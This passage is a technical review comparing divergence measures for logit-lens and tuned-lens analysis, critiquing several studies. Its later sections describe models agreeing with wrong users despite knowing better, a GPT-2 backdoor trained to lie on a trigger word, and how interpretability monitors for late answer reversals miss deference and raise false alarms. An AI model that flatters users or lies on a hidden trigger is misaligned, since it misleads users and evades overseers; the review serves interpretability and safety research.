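Many studies instead add a small constant to the probabilities so that none is zero. This is harmless when all the probabilities are large. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares a model's stated preferences with those that its choices reveal, gives an example with stated probabilities of 0.818 and 0.182 and revealed probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Adding 0.001 to the denominators lowers the KL divergence only from 0.1126 to 0.1111 (the paper uses base-10 logarithms). But if the stated probabilities had been 1 and 0, the result would depend on the constant, which has nothing to do with the model. The divergence would be 1.20 with a constant of 0.001 and 2.70 with a constant of 0.000001.

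In the earlier suppression example, an answer whose probability falls to zero would also score about 3.5 if the researcher adds 0.001, or about 7.6 if the researcher adds 0.000001. Li and colleagues warn that such smoothing tends to give rare tokens too much weight and can produce false positives.

A constant that suits two options can also be far too large for a whole vocabulary. Adding 0.001 to the probability of each of 50,000 tokens adds 50 to a total that should be 1. If we compare a uniform prediction with itself and add the constant only in the denominator, the computed divergence is −3.9 instead of 0. Anyone who smooths should therefore rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 and report the constant.

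### What bounded measures avoid and what they lose

JSD, total variation, Hellinger distance and Fisher-Rao distance all remain finite when some probabilities are zero, so they need no smoothing. Rounding also has little effect on them. If a number format rounds 50,000 probabilities of 10⁻⁸ to zero, the total variation changes by at most about 0.0005.

Smoothing can still return when a study divides one bounded value by another. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* measures how much of the difference between two prompts a layer carries. It copies the layer's state from a prompt with identity cues into a neutral one and computes

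effect = 1 − JSD(patched, cued) / (D + 0.005)

where D is the JSD between the cued and neutral predictions. A copy that changes nothing leaves the numerator at D and should score 0. For D = 0.005, it scores 0.5. The constant therefore creates an apparent effect exactly where the prompts hardly differ. It affects every layer of a given example in the same way, so the ranking of layers, which is what the paper uses the scores for, suffers less than their size.

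Total variation and JSD have a maximum, so they level off as they approach it. In the table of suppression, total variation increases by only 0.001 and JSD by 0.003 when the suppressed answer becomes a thousand times less likely. This is unimportant for checking whether the model dropped the answer, but it matters for measuring how firmly the model excludes it, for example to estimate how hard it would be to bring the answer back.

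Because bounded measures level off, they also hide progress in early layers, where a prediction may have almost no overlap with the final one. Suppose the final answer is nearly certain and its probability at layer ℓ rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) falls from 13.8 to 6.9, while total variation falls from 0.999999 to 0.999 and Fisher-Rao distance from 3.14 to 3.08. If the reading is reliable, KL divergence shows that the layer closed half of the gap in log probability, while the bounded measures barely change.

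Jukić and Titov want their Hellinger training loss to discount tokens to which the student gives very low probability, since the teacher may favour them only because it was given the solution. When we measure how much each layer changes the prediction, we have no such reason to discount a token that has just become likely.

### Logit distance against the change in the prediction

The clearest experimental evidence that these differences matter comes from *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. It compares the squared logit distance with KL(before‖after), and explains their disagreement through a quantity that it calls the *Fisher term*:

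F = ½ · Σ_i p(i)·(δ_i − δ̄)²

Here δ_i is the change in token i's logit, and δ̄ is the average change weighted by the probabilities p. F is thus half the variance of the logit changes among likely tokens, and it approximates KL(before‖after) for small changes. For small opposite shifts in the logits of "cup" and "glass" in the earlier example, F is a quarter of the squared logit distance.

With only two tokens, F is ½·p·(1 − p) times the squared change in log-odds, where p is the probability of one of the tokens. The same small change in log-odds therefore produces an F about 25 times as large when p is 50% as when p is 99%.

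In the experiment on the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, the researchers ran each of the ten models on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens. They used 512 of these documents only to compute averages. In the other 1,024, they replaced the last hidden state's component along those directions with its average. For comparison, they made the same replacement in eight random sets of directions and rescaled each change to the same length.

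The changes along the least amplified directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but they replaced the top token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. Between 85% and 99% of the excess KL divergence involved the two leading tokens, through either a shift between them or a change in their combined probability. These directions separate the leading candidates from each other much more than they separate tokens in general, so logit distance understates their effect on the prediction.

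Two checks support this explanation. At a temperature of 0.5, the changes had 3.6 to 10.4 times the KL divergence of random changes. At a temperature of 8, which spreads the probability over many more tokens, the ratio fell to between 0.09 and 0.30, almost the same as the ratio of squared logit distances. The study also used the Brier divergence, which is the squared Euclidean distance between the probability vectors and gives tiny probabilities hardly any weight. By that measure the changes were still 2.6 to 14.9 times as large as random ones, so the result doesn't depend on KL divergence's sensitivity to rare tokens.

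The median document showed almost no excess loss, while the tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for at least 63% of the total. In the seven Pythia models, the excess was greatest where the model was most confident. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.02 nats in the third of documents with the lowest entropy and from 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the third with the highest. The study examined only the last hidden state, so it doesn't show whether logit distance and KL divergence disagree as much at earlier layers.

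The Fisher term can be a poor approximation near certainty. For the step from 99% to 99.99%, it gives 0.105, about three times the true KL(before‖after) of 0.036. For the reverse step, it gives 0.001, about a ninth of the true value. The study computes exact KL divergences for its main comparison, and anyone who applies the Fisher term to whole layers should also compute them.

### When tiny probabilities matter

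Small probabilities deserve attention mainly when the outputs are dangerous. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may give only safe responses in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, to guide decisions about releasing a model.

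KL divergence has a reputation for sensitivity to rare events, but it barely changes when a rare output becomes less rare. If an edit raises the probability of a dangerous output from one in a billion to one in a million, a billion requests produce about 1,000 cases instead of one. Yet the total variation is only 0.000001, and KL divergence is below 0.00001 nats in both orders. KL(before‖after) is sensitive to likely tokens that become rare, but a rare token that becomes less rare has little weight in either order. The logit distance would be 6.9, which is smaller than the 22 produced by random shifts of 0.1 in the earlier example. Detecting such a change requires choosing the output in advance and tracking its log-odds. For an output several tokens long, this means adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens.

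For most questions about layers, differences between tiny probabilities are noise. A token that rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ is still too unlikely to affect an ordinary answer, and the lens gives little reason to believe the rise is real. The tuned lens's training loss, KL(p_L‖p_ℓ), increases by only about 0.000001 nats when the lens reads a probability of 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁶, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. The logit lens isn't trained, so it doesn't get even that correction. Rounding adds more error, which is easy to estimate by repeating a reading in 32-bit arithmetic. If the log-odds differ by 2 between the two runs, a change of 2 between layers is not evidence that a layer changed the prediction.

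## Have the measures given different results on real models?

Yes, and the differences can be large. In one experiment, a strong positive correlation became negative when KL divergence replaced the JSD, but the measure wasn't the only thing that changed. Most of the other comparisons don't involve layers.

### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on layers in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*. They asked whether reasoning models answer more accurately when, for more of their tokens, the prediction gets close to its final form only in the last layers. Using the logit lens, they computed the JSD between each layer's prediction and the final one. They call a token "deep-thinking" if the JSD first falls to 0.5 or below at least 85% of the way through the network, which means layer 31 or later in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 36 layers.

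They sampled 25 responses to each question and sorted all the responses into five equal groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens. They then calculated the correlation between this share and accuracy across the five groups. For GPT-OSS-120B they repeated the analysis with two other measures, KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) and the cosine similarity of hidden states, on problems from two mathematics competitions:

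| Measure | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine similarity of hidden states | 0.633 | 0.172 |

Chen and colleagues use these results to justify the JSD. They suggest that KL divergence fails because early predictions are flat, spreading probability over many tokens that later layers rule out, which can make the divergence "artificially small".

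This explanation can't be right, because KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) is always at least twice the JSD and so cannot be small where the JSD is large. Flat early predictions make the KL divergence very large. For example, if the final prediction is certain and an early one is spread evenly over 200,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 17.6 bits.

### A threshold that means two different things

The threshold is a likelier cause. Chen and colleagues say they applied the same configuration, apparently including the threshold of 0.5, to all three measures. But a KL divergence of 0.5 is a much stricter requirement than a JSD of 0.5.

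This is easiest to see when the final prediction is nearly certain. Both measures then depend only on the probability that layer ℓ gives to the final token, and each threshold corresponds to a minimum for that probability:

| Threshold for a settled prediction | Minimum probability of the final token |
|---|---|
| JSD of 0.75 bits | 10% |
| JSD of 0.5 bits | 29% |
| JSD of 0.25 bits | 58% |
| KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) of 0.5 bits | 71% |

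To match a JSD of 0.5 bits on these tokens, the KL threshold would have to be about 1.8 bits.

The mismatch also affects uncertain tokens. Any prediction with a KL divergence of at most 0.5 has a JSD of at most 0.25, so the KL version labels at least as many tokens "deep-thinking" as the JSD would with a threshold of 0.25. Chen and colleagues tried this stricter JSD threshold on a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, with a set of graduate-level science questions. The JSD also did worse with it, showing a flatter trend and a lower correlation. They report no similar search for a good KL threshold.

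The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms. Chen and colleagues probably used bits, because they also tried a JSD threshold of 0.75, and the JSD can't exceed 0.693 nats. The argument holds even if they computed the KL divergence in nats, because its threshold would then require a probability of 61%, which is still about twice the JSD's 29%.

Because of this mismatch, the experiment gives little evidence about which measure is better, though the mismatch doesn't explain why the correlation on AIME was negative instead of merely weak. A fairer test would set the threshold for each measure so that every measure labels the same overall share of tokens. The cosine result has the same problem, and hidden-state distances also depend on the choice of coordinates.

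The lens may also be a problem, because the paper's formula multiplies the unnormalised hidden state by the unembedding matrix. If the code does the same, the intermediate logits have the wrong scale. That would act like a wrong softmax temperature and could change the two divergences by different amounts.

### What a correlation over five groups can show

Five points are very few for a correlation. If two quantities were unrelated, five random points would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.698 about 19% of the time, and at least as far as 0.409 about half of the time. (This is only a rough guide, since Chen and colleagues average their results over 30 random seeds.)

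The correlation also measures how closely the trend follows a straight line, regardless of its slope. If accuracy rose evenly from 80.0% in the first group to 80.4% in the last, the correlation could be 1, even though the share of deep-thinking tokens would barely help predict accuracy.

Results for the JSD alone vary about as much as results for different measures. On HMMT 2025, the JSD's correlation for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.972 at the high reasoning setting, 0.941 at medium and 0.305 at low. Going from medium to low reduced the correlation more than switching from the JSD to KL divergence did at medium. Across all 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the JSD's average correlation was 0.687, compared with 0.594 for counting shorter responses as better.

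Response length and question difficulty may explain part of the JSD's success. Hard questions tend to produce longer responses and more mistakes, and a long response may contain many easy tokens, which lower its share of deep-thinking tokens. In an example from the paper, 13.9% of the 27,724 tokens in a wrong answer were deep-thinking, compared with 19.0% of the 3,725 tokens in a correct answer to the same question.

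Another experiment in the paper avoids differences in difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses per question, estimated each response's JSD-based share from its first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among the half with the highest shares. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reached 94.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all the responses. This is better evidence that the JSD-based share is useful, but they report the result only for the JSD. Running the same test with a matched KL threshold would compare the two measures much better than the correlations do.

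### Choosing a layer with the JSD

Chen and colleagues say they use the JSD because it is symmetric and has a maximum value, and that they follow DoLa, a 2023 method for making a model's answers more factual. DoLa contrasts the final logits with those of an earlier layer. For each token, it picks the candidate layer whose prediction has the largest JSD from the final layer's prediction, since a layer that differs more should provide a stronger contrast.

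Neither property matters much for this task. DoLa only has to find the layer whose prediction is farthest from the final one, so it needs no common scale across tokens, and the final prediction is a natural first argument for KL divergence. The choice of measure also hardly matters when the final prediction is nearly certain, because KL(p_L‖p_ℓ), JSD, total variation, Hellinger distance and Fisher-Rao distance all fall as layer ℓ gives more probability to the token the final layer predicts. DoLa would therefore choose the same layer with any of them.

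The choice of measure can change which layer counts as furthest from the final prediction when that prediction is split between tokens. Suppose the final prediction is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the candidate layers predict (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) is larger for the first layer (1.27 against 0.92), because that layer gives only 0.02 to a token whose final probability is 0.5. The JSD is larger for the second (0.27 against 0.18), because that layer gives 0.6 to a token whose final probability is 0. For DoLa, the better measure is the one that leads to more factual answers, which has to be determined by experiment.

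### Finding the sentence behind an answer

Li and colleagues compared more measures, but on final predictions. To test their sentence-deletion method, they counted how often the top-ranked sentence was the one marked as evidence in the dataset. They tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three question sets.

The paper reports that the JSD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the alternatives, which included total variation, Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares distributions using a similarity score for every pair of tokens. This is evidence for the JSD, but the paper shows the results only in plots. Wasserstein distance and MMD also take far more computation, so they could have a worse trade-off even if they were equally accurate. Total variation takes about as much computation as the JSD, so computation can't explain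 a difference between those two.

Li and colleagues don't test several of their objections to KL divergence with experiments. They predict that it would find the right sentence less reliably and agree less with an independent check. They don't report how often swapping the two distributions in KL divergence changes the ranking. Their analysis of layers and attention heads uses only the JSD, so it doesn't test whether unbounded measures make layers hard to compare.

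That analysis compares the JSD with "semantic gain", which measures how much a component moves the model's top token towards the answer. The paper lists rank correlations between 6.65 and 8.06, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The decimal points may be misplaced, but even corrected values wouldn't show that the JSD works better than another measure.

At least one of the sentence scores also looks wrong. The top sentence for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" scores 41.86, which would require at least 42 tokens if each contributes at most one bit.

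The JSD's maximum can be a disadvantage in this task. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and only one of them contains the fact. Deleting sentence A lowers that token's probability from 0.99 to 0.001 and doesn't affect the other tokens. Deleting sentence B doesn't affect the fact but changes the wording slightly, which adds 0.06 bits of JSD at each of the other 19 tokens. The total JSD is 0.95 bits for A and 1.14 for B, which wrongly ranks B above A. KL divergence with the original prediction first gives about 9.8 bits for A and 4.6 for B. Li and colleagues worry that a few tokens can dominate a KL score, but in this example the dominant token is the one that contains the fact.

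### Choosing which tokens to train on

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, swapped measures while avoiding the threshold problem. They trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and had the model write eight responses to each problem. At each position, they measured how far each response's prediction was from the average of the eight, then updated the model only on the 10% of tokens in each response with the largest distances. Because they selected the same share of tokens with every measure, the measures' scales didn't matter.

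The tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of four attempts was.

| Tokens used for training | One attempt | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by JSD | 66.23% | 85.31% |
| Random 10% | 63.65% | 84.99% |
| Top 10% by Wasserstein distance | 60.86% | 82.87% |
| Top 10% by KL divergence | 58.64% | 81.35% |

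On one attempt, the JSD beat KL divergence by 7.6 percentage points but random selection by only 2.6. On four attempts, its lead over random selection was 0.3 points. Random selection also beat both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, so the result raises the question of why those two measures did so poorly as much as it supports the JSD.

Feng and colleagues say that KL divergence tends to miss tokens to which a response gives a much lower probability than the average does. This is plausible. The more common objection, that KL divergence has no maximum, doesn't apply here because each response's own prediction makes up at least an eighth of the average. No token can therefore be more than eight times as likely in the response as in the average, so KL divergence can't exceed log 8, or 2.08 nats, if the individual prediction is its first argument, as their explanation suggests. It also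 reaches its maximum in the same case as the JSD, when the response's prediction shares no tokens with the others. One would expect the two measures to select many of the same tokens, so a gap of 7.6 points is surprising.

Part of the gap may be noise. The paper averages over five random seeds but gives no error bars, and it reports two different scores, 57.45% and 61.51%, for what appears to be the same baseline of training on all tokens. The comparison also has little to do with layers. It averages predictions at the same position across eight responses, which soon diverge, so the average mixes predictions about different texts. Predictions from successive layers are always about the same text.

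### Using the measures as training losses

The clearest comparison that includes Hellinger distance comes from Jukić and Titov's student-teacher experiments. The researchers tested each loss alone and with the two additions in their full method, the Fisher-Rao penalty and the different optimiser. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent. Before training, the model scored 61.4 on problems like those in training and 51.9 on unfamiliar ones.

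| Loss | Similar problems, loss alone | Unfamiliar problems, loss alone | Unfamiliar problems, with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, teacher first | 84.1 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| JSD | 80.7 | 51.8 | 56.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 82.7 | 52.4 | 60.5 |

When only the loss changed, results on unfamiliar problems differed greatly between KL divergence and the two bounded measures, the JSD and squared Hellinger distance, but hardly at all between those two. Their gap of 0.6 points is smaller than the JSD's standard deviation of 0.9 across runs. This fits the tight bounds that relate the two measures.

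With both additions, however, the gap grew to 4.4 points. Training follows the slope of a loss, and two functions with similar values can have quite different slopes. We use only the value when we measure how much a layer changes a prediction, so the first comparison is more relevant.

Jukić and Titov also tried two other forms of KL divergence. Reversing the order of the two distributions gave 44.4% on unfamiliar problems, almost as bad as the original order. A "skewed" version gave 52.7%, slightly better than the JSD. As originally defined, this version mixes a tenth of the teacher's prediction into the student's before computing the divergence, which caps it at log 10, or 2.3 nats. So the damage seems to come from the very large penalties that KL divergence gives to some tokens, and a cap removes most of it. This is a good reason to use a bounded loss, but not specifically the JSD.

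An older comparison involving Fisher-Rao distance comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021), Picot, Messina and colleagues trained classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. The training loss penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the altered image. An existing method, TRADES, measures this difference with KL divergence, and Picot and colleagues used squared Fisher-Rao distance instead.

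When Picot and colleagues replaced a KL penalty with a Fisher-Rao penalty, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, rose from 50.47% to 51.45%, while accuracy on normal images barely changed (85.84% and 85.98%). The Fisher-Rao penalty had a weight of 12 and the KL penalty a weight of 6. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the squared Fisher-Rao distance, so the new penalty was about four times as strong. They chose the weight of 12 so that both methods would have similar accuracy on normal images, which is a sensible way to make the two measures comparable.

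The remaining difference is too small to conclude much about the measures. In another table of the same paper, TRADES with different training settings reaches 52.12% accuracy under attack but loses about one point of accuracy on normal images. Changing the settings thus affected accuracy under attack more than changing the measure did.

None of these experiments compares total variation, Hellinger distance and Fisher-Rao distance on predictions from different layers. Total variation and KL divergence are the more interesting measures to test, since the JSD, Hellinger distance and Fisher-Rao distance rank individual steps in nearly the same order. A test that uses the distance to the final prediction should focus on tokens where that prediction is uncertain, because all the measures rank the layers in nearly the same order when it is almost certain. A test of single steps can use other tokens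 too, since the predictions before and after a middle layer can both be uncertain even if the final one is not.

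## Do models really reverse an answer in their last layers?

Models do sometimes reverse an answer in their last layers, but the best-documented reversals have little to do with deference or lying. Researchers became interested in late reversals through experiments whose prompts contained false examples.

### False examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and then a new text to classify. In one version all the labels were correct, and in another they were all wrong in a consistent way, with positive texts always labelled "negative", for instance. Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 datasets and used the logit lens to read each layer's answer.

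Accuracy was about the same in both versions through the early layers, then split sharply. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the split came at layers 13 to 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones, a decline Halawi and colleagues call *overthinking*. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy when they switched off different parts of the network after layer 16.

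| Part switched off | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Late attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late feed-forward networks only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Switching them off gave nearly the whole gain, which makes sense because the false labels are at earlier positions. Halawi and colleagues then used a toy task to find five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. These heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Removing them narrowed the gap between false and correct examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy on correct examples.

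This is good causal evidence that late heads copy false labels, but only part of the accuracy loss happens late. At layer 16, GPT-J was already 16.3 points less accurate with false examples than with correct ones, and the final gap was 28.1 points. The effect is also unusually clear in GPT-J. Switching off the late layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

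In two-class tasks, Halawi and colleagues' accuracy measure counts the correct label as chosen if its probability is above its own median for the dataset. If a layer's median probability for "positive" is 0.20 and it gives "positive" 0.30 for a certain text, the layer's answer counts as "positive", although "negative" has the other 0.70. The result therefore shows that middle layers sort the texts better than the last layer does, but not that the correct label was ever the more probable one.

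Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works badly. With false examples, accuracy peaked at 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The tuned lens can hide answers that the model later drops, so this replication is stronger evidence than another logit-lens result would be.

### Forbidden words

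Telling a model not to use a certain word produces a much later fall. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers and told it not to use the natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word for 624 of the prompts.

Rana compared cases where the model obeyed the instruction with cases where it disobeyed, using prompts where it would otherwise have given the word a probability of at least 0.8. When the model obeyed, the word's average probability in the logit lens peaked around layer 25 (the layers run from 0 to 27) and then fell to 0.22. Without the instruction, it would have reached 0.93. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising and ended at 0.86.

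To find out which layers apply the instruction, Rana copied hidden states from a run without it into a run with it, one layer at a time. On prompts where the model had obeyed, copying the state after layer 24 or 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. Copying it after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38. The last figure is the difference between the two runs' outputs, because no computation remains after layer 27. Layers 26 and 27 must therefore apply most of the suppression, presumably by reading the instruction from earlier positions.

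Even on the prompts where the model obeyed, layer 27 added about 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit. Its feed-forward network added 9.7 and its attention subtracted 1.2. The word probably lost probability because other words' logits rose more. An answer's probability can fall in the last layers without any component lowering that answer's logit.

The user asked for this fall in the last layers, so a monitor that treated such falls as suspicious would flag answers that followed the instruction and pass those that broke it.

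### Letter counts

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score about 33%, and most models scored close to that. Yet at most layers, a simple classifier could recover the correct count from the hidden state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and that late layers suppress it.

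They base the second half of this claim mainly on the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly, they tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward network of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. The last layer's attention added 9 points, and its feed-forward network added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network produced nearly all of the effect (7.5 points). Larger models and instruction-tuned ones showed much the same pattern.

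The selection of prompts guarantees part of this result. If the model's answer is wrong, the wrong count must lead at the end, so the gap has to finish above zero. The gap can also grow while the correct count gains probability. If the wrong count's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and the correct count's from 0.10 to 0.20, the gap grows by 0.20 even though the correct count's probability doubles. Something like this may have happened in Qwen2.5-3B, where Datta and colleagues report that the last layer raised the favoured answer by about 30 points but widened the gap by only 17. If both figures cover the same prompts, the correct count gained about 13 points.

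The classifier result shows that the network contains the information. But the classifier was less accurate at the position where the model answers, staying below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B, and the correct count is never the top prediction in the lens readings. The model therefore seems to be failing to use the information rather than reversing an answer.

### Injected thoughts

The largest models with a pattern of this kind are Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the models' hidden states and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Without an injection, neither model answered yes (in 30 and 50 trials). With one, up to 54% of Qwen's coherent answers and up to 32% of Llama's were yes, depending on which layer received the vector.

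In trials where the model answered no, the logit lens showed that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was far above its level without an injection, then dropped again in the late layers. Lederman and Mahowald checked whether injections simply push a model towards "yes". On ordinary questions where the answer is obviously no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, injections mostly lowered the ratio.

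That control makes the middle-layer signal more believable, but the model may still be far from answering "yes" at those layers. The paper's main text reports an increase of 10 to 1,000 times, while an appendix reports 10⁶ to 10¹² times. Suppose "yes" is normally a million times less likely than "no" at some layer. A thousandfold increase would still leave "no" ahead by a factor of 1,000, so the model would have no "yes" to reverse. An increase of 10¹² times would put "yes" ahead by a factor of a million. The relative increase alone therefore doesn't show whether the model reversed its answer.

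The signal may also be less specific than the word "detection" suggests. At one setting that produced many detections, Qwen also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials when the prompt said the researcher could give it that feeling.

### Deference and model size

When a user states a wrong opinion, a model may agree even though it can answer the question correctly. *When Truth Is Overridden* traced this behaviour to the late layers of models with about 7 billion parameters. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied the same behaviour in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts offered an answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct.

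For three of the models, Pandey used the logit lens to compute the log-odds between the model's answer token and its opposite at each layer. He averaged these separately over trials where the model disagreed with a wrong user and trials where it agreed, then took the difference between the two averages. The "excess" is the largest difference at any layer minus the difference at the final layer.

| Model | Largest difference | Reached at layer | Final difference | Excess |
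|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 | 19 of 26 | 8.9 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 30 of 32 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 80 of 80 | 1.9 | 0% |

Pandey interprets this to mean that small models detect the user's error and override it late, while in large models the override is spread over many layers and leaves no visible peak. But the measure can't show an override within a single trial. Suppose that in trials where the model disagrees, the log-odds of disagreeing average 15 at a middle layer and 8 at the end, and that in trials where it agrees, they average −5 and −1. The difference between the two groups falls from 20 to 9, close to the figures for Gemma, even though the log-odds in the second group favoured agreement throughout.

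A lens that makes middle layers look too confident would also inflate the difference there without any change in which answer leads.

The trend with size rests on three models from three different developers, so they differ in more than size. Other evidence on scale is mixed. Halawi and colleagues found overthinking in Pythia models regardless of size, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, both much larger than Llama-3.1-70B, also show a late drop, though on a very different task. Deference can occur without a late reversal, but we can't yet say that late reversals disappear as models grow.

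*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reason why a reversal might be missing. The researchers trained a tuned lens for Qwen2.5-7B and two other models, and compared the logit of the answer each model gives to a neutral prompt with the logit of the answer a biased prompt suggests. On neutral prompts, Qwen's preference between the two answers stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose only late. If a preference normally forms this late, a user's opinion can decide it without reversing an earlier one. The tuned lens itself may be part of the reason the preference stays near zero in the early layers.

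### What a monitor would miss

Pandey found no late override in Llama-3.1-70B with the lens, but his other methods did find a signal that the user was wrong. He ranked attention heads by how much their output differs between prompts with wrong and right user opinions, then ranked them again using false and true statements. In this model, 57 of the top 72 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Removing the direction that separates wrong from right opinions made the model agree with wrong users 10.5 percentage points more often. So the model uses this signal to avoid agreeing with wrong users, even though the lens shows no rise and fall.

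That experiment shows that the signal helps the model disagree. Whether the signal is also there when the model agrees is a separate matter, and Qwen3-8B gives better evidence on it. That model agreed with wrong users on every test prompt. A classifier trained on its hidden states to tell wrong user opinions from right ones could also tell false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. (AUROC is the chance that a random false statement gets a higher score than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

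A monitor that flags late reversals would therefore miss some deference and raise many false alarms, because ordinary text and instructions can also produce late changes. Suppose a model defers in 100 of 10,000 answers, and a late reversal occurs in 60 of those 100 and in 5% of the other 9,900. The monitor would raise 555 alarms, of which 60 would be correct. If a larger model reverses its answer no more often when it defers than at other times, the alarms would be no better than picking answers at random.

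Because of both problems, a missing reversal isn't evidence that a model is sincere, and developers can't assume that a monitor tested on a small model will work on a large one. Classifiers that read the hidden states directly don't need a reversal, but they aren't ready either. In four models, Pandey's classifiers had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 when he trained them on deference and tested them on false statements. He estimates that a working monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms.

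Another option is to look for any unusual trajectory in the model's predictions across layers. Belrose and colleagues tried this on prompts with an injected command to print a wrong answer. They trained standard outlier detectors only on normal prompts, using the tuned-lens probabilities of each answer at every layer. The best detector was almost perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler method that used one middle layer's hidden state did at least as well on eight of the nine, so the trajectory added little.

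### A failed search for the truth in GPT-2

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for suppressed answers more directly by fine-tuning two small GPT-2 models to answer factual questions correctly, but to give a specific wrong answer when the question contained a trigger word. If such a model first computes the correct answer and then suppresses it, that answer should appear in a middle layer. The logit lens recovered it in only 5% to 15% of cases.

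Nyoma blames the lens, writing that GPT-2's middle layers do not decode cleanly. This is possible, but the logit lens works comparatively well on GPT-2. The hypothesis may be wrong instead. Fine-tuning rewarded the model for giving a fixed wrong answer when the trigger appeared with the question, and the model could learn to do that without computing the correct answer.

Comparing the lying runs with honest ones, where the trigger is absent, could distinguish the two explanations. If the lens finds the correct answer in the middle layers of the honest runs but not the lying ones, the lens works and the model probably produces the lie by a different process. If the lens finds the correct answer in neither, the test provides little evidence about suppression. Nyoma doesn't report this comparison.

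In a test that needs no lens, he added the average difference between honest and deceptive hidden states to the deceptive runs. This raised the number of correct answers on 20 new facts from 7.7 to 10.0, averaged over three training runs. The correct answer is thus only slightly easier to elicit than to read with the lens, which is weak evidence against the idea that it remains intact in the network and the lens fails to show it.

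Nyoma counted the different top tokens across the upper layers and found more in deceptive runs. In the smaller model, this count separated deceptive from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.92. It separated deceptive runs from those of a model trained only to give wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97. A trajectory can therefore show that something unusual happened even if it doesn't contain the suppressed answer. Part of the difference in counts may come from the trigger word, which only the deceptive prompts contain.

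### Suppression, correction or artefact

A late change of answer can have at least three causes, and a single trajectory looks much the same for all of them.

**A suppressed answer** is one that earlier layers supported but late layers override because of something in the prompt, such as false labels, a user's opinion or an instruction. The answer should remain if we remove that part of the prompt, or if we remove the components that carry its influence, as Halawi and colleagues did with their five heads. Suppression needn't be dishonest, since a model also suppresses an answer when it avoids a forbidden word.

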